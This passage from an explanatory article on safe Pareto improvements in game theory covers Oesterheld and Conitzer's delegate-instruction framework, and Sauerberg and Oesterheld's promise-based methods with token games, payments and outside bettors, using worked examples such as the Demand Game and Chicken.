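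The Center on Long-Term Risk names single combat as one of two older customs that are precedents for safe Pareto improvements in general. Two champions fight in place of their armies. This limits deaths, but it can change who wins, because the weaker army may have the better fighter. A stronger army then has reason to decline. The army whose champion loses can also still fight. In the Book of Samuel, Goliath proposes that the loser's people will serve the winner's, but when David kills him, the Philistines flee instead of submitting.

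In counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains, a warrior could win great honour by touching an armed enemy and getting away, in some cases more than by killing him. Both sides cared about the touch even though it did no physical harm, much as both sides care about a surrogate threat. But the honour depended on the risk of being killed, so the custom never replaced real violence. It also relied on shared values, so a United States Army soldier who did not know the custom had little reason to treat a touch as a defeat.

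## Safe Pareto improvements through instructions to delegates

In work first published in 2021 and expanded in 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for ways to replace a destructive contest with a less harmful one without changing the winner. Settling a war by single combat may not meet this condition, because it can change who wins. In their theory, delegates play a game on behalf of principals. Each principal trusts its delegate's skill and knows that the delegate has no conflicting interests, but can't predict what it will do.

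By default, each principal tells its delegate to play the game as well as it can. The principals may instead agree to forbid some actions and to instruct the delegates to value outcomes differently than the principals do. These new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the default instructions.

### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where oil has been found. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first.

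| | Bobbesia: Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries are armed and demand the desert, they go to war. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which resemble Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium of this smaller game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The commissions may not play this equilibrium, but the countries don't need to guess whether they will.

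Suppose both countries tell their commissions to stay unarmed and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were a war. They could do this by paying the commissions according to the following table.

| | Bobbesia: Demand, unarmed | Bobbesia: Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: Demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: Refrain, unarmed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed part of the original game. If the commissions play both games the same way, each outcome they could have reached under the default instructions has a counterpart under the new ones.

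| Default outcome (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Countries' payoffs | New outcome | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, armed | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Demand, refrain, armed | 2, 0 | Demand, refrain, unarmed | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand, armed | 0, 2 | Refrain, demand, unarmed | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain, armed | 1, 1 | Both refrain, unarmed | 1, 1 |

The commissions want to avoid both making unarmed demands as much as they wanted to avoid war, but that outcome does not harm the countries. In the other three rows, both countries' payoffs are unchanged. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

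A treaty that only banned armies would not be safe. Under the countries' real payoffs, an unarmed commission does better by demanding the desert, whatever the other commission does. Both would therefore demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 without the treaty would be worse off. The altered payoffs make demanding the desert as risky as it was with armies, so a commission that would have backed down in the armed game still does.

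The instructions also have to be conditional, because a country that secretly armed could get 5 from an unarmed neighbour. Each country could submit a variant of CliqueBot that plays the unarmed game where CliqueBot would cooperate and demands the desert with an army where it would defect. A country that submits anything else then gets at most 0, which is no more than it would get from any outcome of the unarmed game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can arise in a program equilibrium like this one if the default instructions give each principal at least its guaranteed minimum on average. Their programs include a command to play a given game, so the principal does not have to specify how the delegate plays it.

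### Why not agree on a fair split?

Aliceland and Bobbesia could instead agree to share the desert, for a payoff of 1 each. They would have to agree that sharing was fair, or that it was better for both than the default. Optimism can prevent this, as it did with the coin toss in Chicken. Suppose each country is 90% sure that the other's commission will back down, and otherwise expects war. Each then expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 from the default instructions, more than the 1 from sharing, so both refuse to share.

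Under the SPI, each country expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Both therefore prefer it to the default, even though their disagreement remains unsettled. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that SPIs of this kind leave each side's demands unchanged, so they don't make clashes or exploitation more likely.

Because demands stay the same, an SPI also does little for a party that was going to get a bad deal. If Bobbesia's commission would have backed down, Bobbesia gets 0 either way. The countries still have to agree on how their commissions would respond to the new instructions and, if several SPIs are available, on which one to use.

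### The formal definition

Let Γ be the original game, with payoffs u. A subset game Γˢ keeps some or all of each player's actions and may assign them entirely different payoffs. Π(Γ) is the outcome the delegates reach when told to play Γ. The principals treat this outcome as a random variable, but they don't have to know its probabilities.

Oesterheld and Conitzer define Γˢ as an SPI on Γ if, with certainty,

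u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every principal. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' original payoffs, since the altered ones matter only to the delegates. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better than under the default.

The principals don't know how the delegates will play, so to prove such an inequality they need to know how play in one game relates to play in the other. An outcome correspondence Φ assigns to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of another game Γ′. The notation Γ ∼Φ Γ′ means that Π(Γ′) is certain to be in Φ(Π(Γ)), so if Φ assigns the empty set to an outcome of Γ, the delegates never reach that outcome.

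If the correspondence Φ links Γ to Γ′ and Ψ links Γ′ to Γ″, then applying Φ and then Ψ links Γ to Γ″. A correspondence also works in reverse, and it remains true if it is made less precise. The least precise correspondence links every outcome of one game to every outcome of the other, so it is always true but usually useless.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if there is a true correspondence from Γ to Γˢ that links each outcome only to outcomes at least as good for every principal. For the Demand Game, the proof has two links:

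- From the full game to its armed part, each of the four armed outcomes corresponds to itself and the other twelve to nothing.
- From the armed part to the instructed game, each armed action corresponds to its unarmed version.

Chaining the two gives the matching of outcomes shown above, and checking its four rows completes the proof.

### Are the two assumptions plausible?

Each link depends on an assumption about the delegates. The dominance assumption is that they never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing one doesn't affect how they play the rest of the game. The isomorphism assumption is that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and no strictly dominated actions. Games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. For example, a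 delegate should act the same way whether its commission is paid in cents or dollars.

Game theorists have rarely questioned the assumption that strictly dominated actions can be eliminated, and no Nash equilibrium uses such actions. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the assumption becomes implausible if the delegates can make commitments of their own or play repeatedly. Two commissions that could bind themselves might agree to disarm without any instructions. People are also less consistent than the assumption requires. Many cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, and shoppers are more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version of it is also available.

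The assumption can't simply be extended to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The order in which an analyst removes strictly dominated actions doesn't affect which actions remain, but with weakly dominated actions it can, so the resulting correspondences could contradict each other.

The isomorphism assumption is more open to doubt. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on an outcome because of its name or context, and neither appears in a payoff table. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context should be part of the game's description. The assumption would then cover only games whose contexts also match.

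This reply makes the assumption more plausible but harder to apply, because an SPI is meant to change the context. If Bobbesia's commission cares about deaths as well as its pay, it might make a demand in the unarmed game, where nobody dies, that it would not have dared to make with armies involved. Suppose Aliceland's commission would have got the whole desert in the armed game, but both commissions now make unarmed demands. Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2, so the new instructions were not safe for it. For the instructions to be safe, the delegates have to respond to the payoffs in them as they would have responded to real ones.

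Delegates can't be assumed to respect every isomorphism between games, because some games are symmetric. In rock-paper-scissors, replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock leaves the structure of the game unchanged. If delegates had to respect every isomorphism, one that plays rock would also have to play paper in the same game. The assumption is therefore only that at least one isomorphism between two games maps how the delegates play one to how they play the other. The principals don't need to know which one, because if one isomorphism makes no principal worse off, none of the others does either.

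Oesterheld and Conitzer also check that the two assumptions are compatible. They imagine that each delegate has a book with a page for every possible structure of a game without dominated actions, and that each page recommends one action. The delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the page with the same structure and translates the recommendation back into the original game. These delegates satisfy both assumptions. Their books may still recommend incompatible demands, so they can end up at war under the default instructions.

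### When one side can act alone

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions. If Aliceland's commission alone stayed unarmed, Bobbesia's would arm and invade. But in some games, one principal can create an SPI by itself.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two players each send a robot to work on project A or project B. The robots work better together, but Player 1 prefers A and Player 2 prefers B. The robots also share a resource. Robot 2 manages it and can either control access tightly or leave access free, while Robot 1 can steal from it or refrain.

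| | Robot 2: Control, A | Control, B | Free, A | Free, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: Steal, A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Refrain, B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining. Once Robot 2 expects theft, tight control strictly dominates free access. This leaves the four cells at the top left, where the robots still have to settle on a project.

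Player 1 can instruct its robot to refrain, and to value the four outcomes at the bottom right at 4, 1, 1 and 2, the same as the corresponding outcomes at the top left. Robot 2 then does better to leave access free. Its payoffs at the bottom right are 3, 2, 2 and 5, each 1 more than in the corresponding cell at the top left. The new game therefore has the same structure as the old one, even though Player 2 has changed nothing. If both robots would have worked on A, the players now get 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. Both players also gain in the other three cases.

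The altered payoffs might also change which project the robots settle on. In the original game, Player 1 gains 3 by choosing A if Robot 2 works on A, and loses 1 by choosing A if Robot 2 works on B. With its real payoffs after refraining, Player 1 would gain only 2 in the first case and still lose 1 in the second, so choosing A would be relatively less attractive.

More generally, one player can create an SPI alone if the other players' own payoffs already give the replacement game the right structure, and if any actions those players have outside that game become dominated.

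A player who can commit this way might prefer to do so more selfishly. Player 1 could order its robot to refrain and work on A. Player 1 would then get 5, and Player 2 would get 3 instead of the 4 it would have got if both robots had worked on B by default. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people in Player 2's position often retaliate against a commitment they see as unfair, and note that experimental ultimatum games often end in equal splits. A player may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for accepting SPIs is an advantage. A unilateral SPI is therefore most useful against an opponent who would punish an ordinary attempt to move first.

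### How hard it is to find an SPI

To look for an SPI by hand, an analyst would first remove all dominated actions, which is quick, and then assign each remaining action to an action in the original game so that no outcome becomes worse for any principal. In the Demand Game, each country has two remaining actions and four to assign them to, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible assignments. Only two never hurt either country. One changes nothing, and the other switches to the unarmed actions.

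The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of actions. If each of two players has 20 actions, of which 10 remain after elimination, there are about 4.5 × 10²³ assignments. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players and only one changing its instructions. A proposed SPI is therefore quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

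The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether one network contains a copy of another. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn both networks into parts of a payoff table, in which a pair of points is worth 1 to a player if connected and 0 if not. An assignment that never lowers a payoff must map every connection in the small network to a connection in the large one, so finding an SPI amounts to finding the copy.

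The result concerns the worst case. If only a few actions remain after elimination, a computer can try every assignment, even if the original game was large. Principals can also benefit from one obvious SPI without searching for all of them.

### What better coordination adds

Symmetric Chicken has no dominated actions, so there are no unused outcomes to replace the collision, and the kind of instructions described so far can't safely improve on it. A safe improvement is possible if the delegates first choose tokens that have no effect of their own, and the principals decide in advance what the delegates will do for each pair of tokens.

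The drivers' delegates could each choose a token marked Dare or Swerve. If both choose Dare, both swerve. Otherwise, each follows its own token. Each delegate must still value a pair of Dare tokens at −9, so that it chooses as cautiously as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this might not work for real games of Chicken, because a driver may earn admiration only by accepting the risk of a crash.

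Coordination of this kind also makes SPIs easier to find. For each outcome the delegates might reach, the principals can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check quickly whether some lottery over the original outcomes would be better for one principal and no worse for the others. If such a lottery exists, they can replace that outcome with the lottery and leave the rest unchanged.

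Principals who insist on safety may have to give up deals that would benefit them both on average. Suppose two delegates play a game similar to Chicken that always ends with 4 for one principal and 0 for the other, with each equally likely to get the 4. Each principal averages 2. Both would do better on average with a compromise worth 3 to each, which their delegates would never choose. But no SPI can produce that compromise, because the principal who would have received 4 would lose 1.

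If the principals can coordinate like this, they lose nothing by requiring safety in the armed part of the Demand Game. The two payoffs there add up to 2 unless there is a war, so the countries can gain jointly only by avoiding war. Any change that raises both countries' average payoffs has an equivalent SPI.

### Broader definitions

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines an SPI, without mentioning delegates, as a transformation f of the combination of strategies that all the agents will follow. For every combination p that they might follow, every agent must do at least as well under f(p) as under p.

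In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, p consists of the game the delegates receive and how they play games. The transformation changes only the game, and P contains every way of playing that satisfies the two assumptions. The broader definition also covers agents that act for themselves, such as those that use renegotiation programs. Under either definition, an SPI improves on the strategies in P but may be worse than some strategy outside it, so being an SPI does not fully justify its use.

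*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) generalised the theory in another direction. In its setting, someone chooses which game other people will play, and may care about one player, all of them, or something else, such as an auctioneer's profit. The available games need not come from a single original game, and the theory allows any assumptions about how their outcomes correspond. The general term is "safe improvement" because the chooser's preferences need not be Pareto preferences.

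Suppose an organiser who wants the best for two drivers can either have them play Symmetric Chicken or pay each of them 4. Neither choice is safe, because the payment is better for both drivers if they would have crashed but worse for a driver who would have got 5. Halving every payoff in Chicken and then adding 3 gives a safe improvement on the original game. The structure stays the same, and the payoffs −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5.

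The paper represents such problems as binary constraint structures. These consist of variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and rules about which pairs of values can occur together. In a sudoku, for example, each cell is a variable and the rules forbid equal digits in the same row, column or box. In the theory, each game is a variable, its value is the outcome the players reach, and the outcome correspondences are the rules. A solution is a combination of outcomes that obeys all the rules. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every solution.

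### Which improvements can simple reasoning find?

Chaining correspondences usually involves combining a few rules at a time, as in solving a sudoku. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a rule missing from the earlier theory, which allows two correspondences between the same games to be combined by keeping only the pairs that both allow.

These rules can miss valid conclusions. Suppose that four cells must all contain different digits and only three digits are available. There is no solution, but the rules can't show this because each rule involves at most three cells, and any three cells can be filled. Building on this example, Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a consistent set of assumptions about games that implies an SPI the rules can't derive. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem as long as each rule involves a limited number of correspondences, because the rules will still fail on a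 larger puzzle of the same kind.

With arbitrary correspondences, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A negative answer can be verified quickly from a single solution in which the new game's outcome is not at least as good. Confirming a positive answer requires ruling out every such solution, and there is probably no method that always does so quickly. The problem is just as hard even if every game is small and the chooser has ordinary Pareto preferences.

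The rules do find everything that follows, and quickly, if the correspondences satisfy a condition called max-closedness. This requires ranking each game's outcomes, not necessarily by how good they are, so that whenever a correspondence allows x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, it also allows the higher-ranked of the two x's with the higher-ranked of the two y's. The dominance and isomorphism assumptions satisfy this condition. So does the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomizes, although Oesterheld and Conitzer find that assumption questionable when a game has several such equilibria.

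They also consider an assumption about games in which two players can coordinate on a risky action or a safe one.

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Safe | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the first player's payoffs from the risky action rise to 9 and 1, and the second player's incentives also shift slightly towards it. It seems reasonable to assume that a player who would have chosen the risky action before still will, and that a player who would have played safe may choose either action. This assumption is also max-closed. But it doesn't make the new game a safe improvement, because if both players would have played safe for 7 each, only one of them might switch to the risky action, which would leave both worse off.

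In practice, the speed of inference depends largely on the kind of knowledge the principals use. If they rely on general principles such as these, inference is quick for a given list of games. The hard cases in the proof use detailed contextual knowledge, for example that players who settle on one outcome in one game will settle on one of two particular outcomes in another.

Finding an SPI on a single game remains NP-complete under the dominance and isomorphism assumptions, because the principals can assign any payoffs they like and so have infinitely many possible instructions to choose from. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that whenever an SPI follows from assumptions about infinitely many games, it also follows from assumptions about finitely many of them. This extends the earlier complexity result from SPIs that the simple rules could derive to every SPI that follows from the two assumptions.

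## Safe Pareto improvements through promises that can be checked

In the Demand Game, the altered instructions protect Aliceland only if Bobbesia's commission really fears both sides making unarmed demands as much as it fears a war. Bobbesia could publish the agreed pay table and privately promise to refund the commission's losses. The commission would then demand the desert without hesitation, and Aliceland would see only an unarmed demand, which the agreement allows.

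Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme for delegates therefore requires each side to see how the other's delegate makes decisions. That may be possible with some software, but it seems out of reach when the people with a stake in the outcome decide for themselves. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead use promises about what the players will do, which others can check afterwards by observing the game. Because others can detect a breach, a court or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce these promises. The players can also play the modified game themselves, without delegates. The proofs still assume that players avoid strictly dominated actions and play games with the same structure in the same way.

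### Giving up an action

The simplest promise of this kind is disarmament, in which one or more players give up certain actions. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the harm from loopholes but makes the deal less flexible.

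Alice always gains by using loopholes, so Bob expects her to and insists on a simple contract. Bob can accept a complicated contract if Alice promises in front of their friends not to use loopholes, and breaking that promise would hurt her reputation with them more than the loopholes could benefit her.

| Demands (Alice, Bob) | Default: loopholes, simple contract | After the promise: no loopholes, complicated contract |
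|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Low, medium | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Low, high | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Medium, low | 4, 3 | 5, 4 |
| Medium, medium | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| High, low | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Any other pair | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Every payoff rises by 1, so Alice and Bob face the same bargaining problem as before and both do better whatever they demand. The argument requires Bob to gain at least a little from choosing a complicated contract over a simple one. In the published example, he is indifferent between the two once the loopholes are gone, so strict dominance doesn't rule out the simple one. Slightly lowering his payoffs from simple contracts without loopholes would fix this.

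Disarmament can't help in Symmetric Chicken, where giving up Dare would hurt a driver who would have got 5. It works only if the game has another part that is better for everyone and that the players would reach after giving up some actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even if there are two players and only one gives anything up. Checking a single proposed disarmament can also be difficult, because an analyst has to determine whether the remaining game is the original with its actions relabelled. This is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Computer scientists generally believe that this problem is easier than the NP-complete ones, but no known method solves it quickly in every case.

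### Acting on the result of a token game

Promises can also cover what the players will do after a token game, a game played only with symbols. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the full passage, including the other's established waters, or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with its navy or with an announcement. If only one country claims the full passage, international outrage lowers its payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 10. Both countries therefore claim only the disputed part by default.

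| | Both claim the disputed part (default) | Both claim the full passage |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Country 1 sends navy, Country 2 announces | 5, 0 | 8, −1 |
| Country 1 announces, Country 2 sends navy | 0, 5 | −1, 8 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −50, −50 |

If each country expects to get 5 by default, they can't agree on an outcome, since no outcome or lottery gives both more than 3.5. Instead, they promise in advance what they will do for each pair of words they might write. Each then privately writes "Navy" or "Announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together.

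| Papers | Default payoffs | New average payoffs | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, Announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 80% of the time, both claim the full passage and a fair draw decides which one sends its navy; 20% of the time, both announce claims to the disputed part |
| Navy, Announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the full passage; Country 1 sends its navy with probability 2/3, otherwise Country 2 does |
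| Announce, Navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the roles reversed |
| Navy, Navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Both claim the disputed part; half the time both announce, and half the time both send their navies |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the default game. The countries should therefore choose their papers as they would have chosen their real actions, and neither does worse on average in any row. Nobody has told them to value anything differently. Writing "Navy" is still risky because if both countries write it, they go to war half the time.

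The countries also need a random draw that neither controls. They can make one by combining secret numbers, as in the commitment folk theorem. Everyone can check afterwards that both countries did what the draw required.

The improvement is guaranteed only on average over the draw. In the second row, Country 2 would have got 0 by default. It now averages 2 but gets −1 two times in three. After such a draw, it could get 10 instead by breaking its promise and claiming only the disputed part, so the penalty for a breach has to exceed 11. In a longer version of the paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that token games without lotteries give each player exactly its promised payoff but allow fewer SPIs.

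### When a token game can help

Linear programming can quickly determine whether a game has a token-game SPI with lotteries. Without lotteries, a quick method exists for any fixed number of players, but its running time grows steeply as players are added.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also give an exact rule for two players and lotteries. It concerns the outcomes that remain after an analyst has eliminated dominated actions. Call one of these outcomes efficient if no outcome or lottery in the whole game is better for one player and no worse for the other. Provided the remaining outcomes don't all have the same payoffs:

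- If none of them is efficient, an SPI exists.
- If the efficient ones have two or more different pairs of payoffs, there is no SPI beyond agreeing on a single outcome, and that isn't possible here either.
- If there is exactly one efficient pair of payoffs, an SPI exists if each player's payoff in it is that player's highest or lowest. If this is true of only one player, an SPI exists only if that player's other payoffs can all rise slightly while the opponent's stay the same. If it is true of neither, there is no SPI.

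The rule follows from the requirement that the token game have the same structure, which means that a single formula (multiply by a positive number, then add a constant) converts all of a player's old payoffs into new ones. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, since raising one player's would lower the other's. If two different payoffs of a player stay fixed, the formula can't change any of that player's payoffs. If one payoff in the middle of the range stays fixed, the formula can raise the payoffs above it only by lowering those below, and can raise those below only by lowering those above.

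Symmetric Chicken has three efficient outcomes, with payoffs of (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), so no token game of this kind can safely improve on it.

### Revealing the default choice

The players have more options if they can prove what they would have done by default. In the earlier game with two robots, Player 1 could promise that its robot will not steal and will work on whichever project it would have chosen if stealing. Others can check this promise only if they can learn the default choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they might learn it if, for instance, the player is known to copy a public figure or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Finding an SPI in which only one player makes such a promise is NP-hard, even with two players.

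The problem becomes easy if all players can reveal their defaults. They can replace any inefficient default outcome with a better one and keep the others unchanged, so an SPI exists whenever any remaining outcome is inefficient. In Symmetric Chicken, they could again replace a crash with both swerving.

As before, this works only if the drivers made their default choices as though a crash would be real. The token games in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* avoid this problem because the players take the new consequences into account when they choose their tokens.

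### Destroying some of the payoff

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study token games in which the players can also promise to burn utility, which means deliberately destroying part of their own payoff, for example by publicly destroying money. Chicken with Concede shows how burning utility can make players better off.

| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve | Player 2: Concede |
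|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1: Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes by default. Of the four remaining outcomes, only (1, 5) is efficient, so its payoffs have to stay the same. A payoff of 1 is in the middle of Player 1's range, so none of Player 1's payoffs can change. Since 5 is Player 2's highest default payoff, Player 2's other payoffs could still rise towards it.

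The crash prevents this in a plain token game. When both choose Dare, Player 1 would still have to get −9, but Player 2 would have to get more than −9. No lottery can achieve that, because Player 1 gets as little as −9 only if the players crash for certain. With burning, both players can swerve for 3 each, and then Player 1 destroys 12 and Player 2 destroys 8, which leaves them with −9 and −5.

Burning helps by keeping an outcome as bad for one player as it was before, so that this player's incentives stay the same while the other gains. In two-player games where plain token games offer no SPI, burning can produce an SPI, but only one of the players benefits from it. Linear programming again finds these SPIs quickly.

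### Payments between the players

Both players can gain in Chicken with Concede if they can pay each other. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game, each default payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

| Tokens | Default payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, for 8 and 0, and Player 1 pays 3 |
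| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

By default, a driver gains 2 by daring against an opponent who swerves and loses 10 by daring against one who dares. In the token game, these amounts halve to 1 and 5, so daring is exactly as tempting as before. If the players choose their tokens according to the mixed equilibrium, each expects a payoff of 3.83 instead of 2.67. They could also avoid the remaining crashes without changing any payoff if, after two Dare tokens, Player 2 conceded, Player 1 paid 4, and each burned 6.

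The game has another SPI, in which the players use payments to raise every default payoff by exactly 1. A driver who expected to Dare against a swerving opponent would prefer this second SPI, which would give it 6 instead of 5.

Payments can help even in games without dominated actions. Asymmetric Chicken is the same as Symmetric Chicken, except that Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves. That outcome alone now has the highest total payoff, 7, so the players can use payments to improve on every other outcome.

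| Tokens | Default payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, Swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

In the third row, for example, Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves and Player 1 pays 4. Player 2 gains nothing in any row. The outcome worth (6, 1) must keep its payoffs because its total is already as high as possible, and 1 is in the middle of Player 2's range.

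Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI with payments exists if none of the outcomes left after elimination has the highest total payoff in the game. If some do, an SPI exists only if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, this payoff is that player's highest or lowest, and the player has at least one other possible payoff. Symmetric Chicken fails this test because three of its outcomes have the highest total and each player's payoff differs among them. The result assumes that payments lose no value in transfer and that the players never run out of money.

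### Selling the losses to an outsider

Even with payments, the players in Chicken with Concede have to waste something when both choose Dare. They can't keep the wasted amount or give it to a cause they value, since that would make daring less risky. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell it in advance to an outside bettor.

In Symmetric Chicken, the drivers promise never to crash, whatever tokens they choose. Afterwards, they make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the tokens would have produced in the original game. If both choose Dare, both swerve and get 3 each, then each pays 12 to the holder of a security, which leaves each driver with −9. The security is worth 24 if both tokens are Dare and nothing otherwise. The drivers sell it before they choose their tokens and split the price equally.

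A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium puts the chance of two Dare tokens at 1/36 and so values the security at 24/36 = 2/3. At this price, each driver gets an extra 1/3 whatever happens, so the structure of the game doesn't change. If the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, their total expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows.

The drivers don't have to share the bettor's beliefs. Two drivers who are each sure the other will swerve still gain 1/3. A bettor who thought two Dare tokens only 1% likely would pay up to 0.24. Even a very cautious bettor should pay something, because the security never costs its holder anything after the purchase. But the bettor is taking an ordinary gamble and may lose the price paid.

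For the sale to leave play unchanged, Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions:

- **No earlier commitments.** Apart from agreeing to the token game, the drivers commit to nothing before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by committing to Dare more often.
- **No influence by the bettor.** Buying the security is the bettor's only contact with the drivers. A bettor who stands to collect 24 from two Dare tokens would have a strong motive to provoke them.
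- **No learning from the price.** A high price would suggest that somebody expects the drivers to Dare, which might change what they expect of each other. A third party can hold the money and keep the price secret until they have played.

The drivers must also be able to transfer enough to leave themselves as badly off as a crash would. That is hard to imagine if the crash would kill them, but easier if they are fighting over something divisible. In the pie game with demands of 60% and 40%, the security would entitle its holder to the whole pie if both players demanded 60%, and to the unclaimed 20% if both demanded 40%. In the mixed equilibrium, these cases have probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9, so the security is worth 20% of the pie on average. Each player then expects 50% instead of 40%, and neither ever has to give up more than its share of the pie.

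If the bettor will pay whenever the security has any expected value, an SPI of this kind exists in almost every game. The exceptions are games in which all outcomes left after elimination have the same total and no eliminated outcome has a higher total. Groups playing separate games could swap their securities instead of selling them. Nobody would then have to estimate probabilities, but each group's gain would depend on how the other group played.

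### How often random games have an SPI

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They excluded outside bettors, a case the theory already answers almost completely.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
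| Altered payoffs for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Plain token games | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments produce an SPI far more often than any other method, but in 33% of all games their SPIs benefit only one player, as in Asymmetric Chicken. If both players must gain, they succeed only slightly more often than altered payoffs with payments. Burning makes almost no difference to how often both players gain, which is expected given the proof that it can add only one-sided improvements where plain token games fail.

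If players also avoid actions that are worse than some random mixture of others, the share rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. The overall pattern stays the same when the payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution instead.

But random games may not resemble real conflicts. When payoffs are independent, an outcome that is good for one player is on average no worse for the other. In a dispute over a fixed resource, one side's gain is the other's loss, and every complete division is efficient. None of the methods in the table can safely improve on the pie game with demands of 60% and 40%. On the other hand, few large random games have dominated actions, while a conflict in which both sides feel compelled to arm may resemble the Demand Game, which has an SPI.

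## Whether each agent has reason to take part

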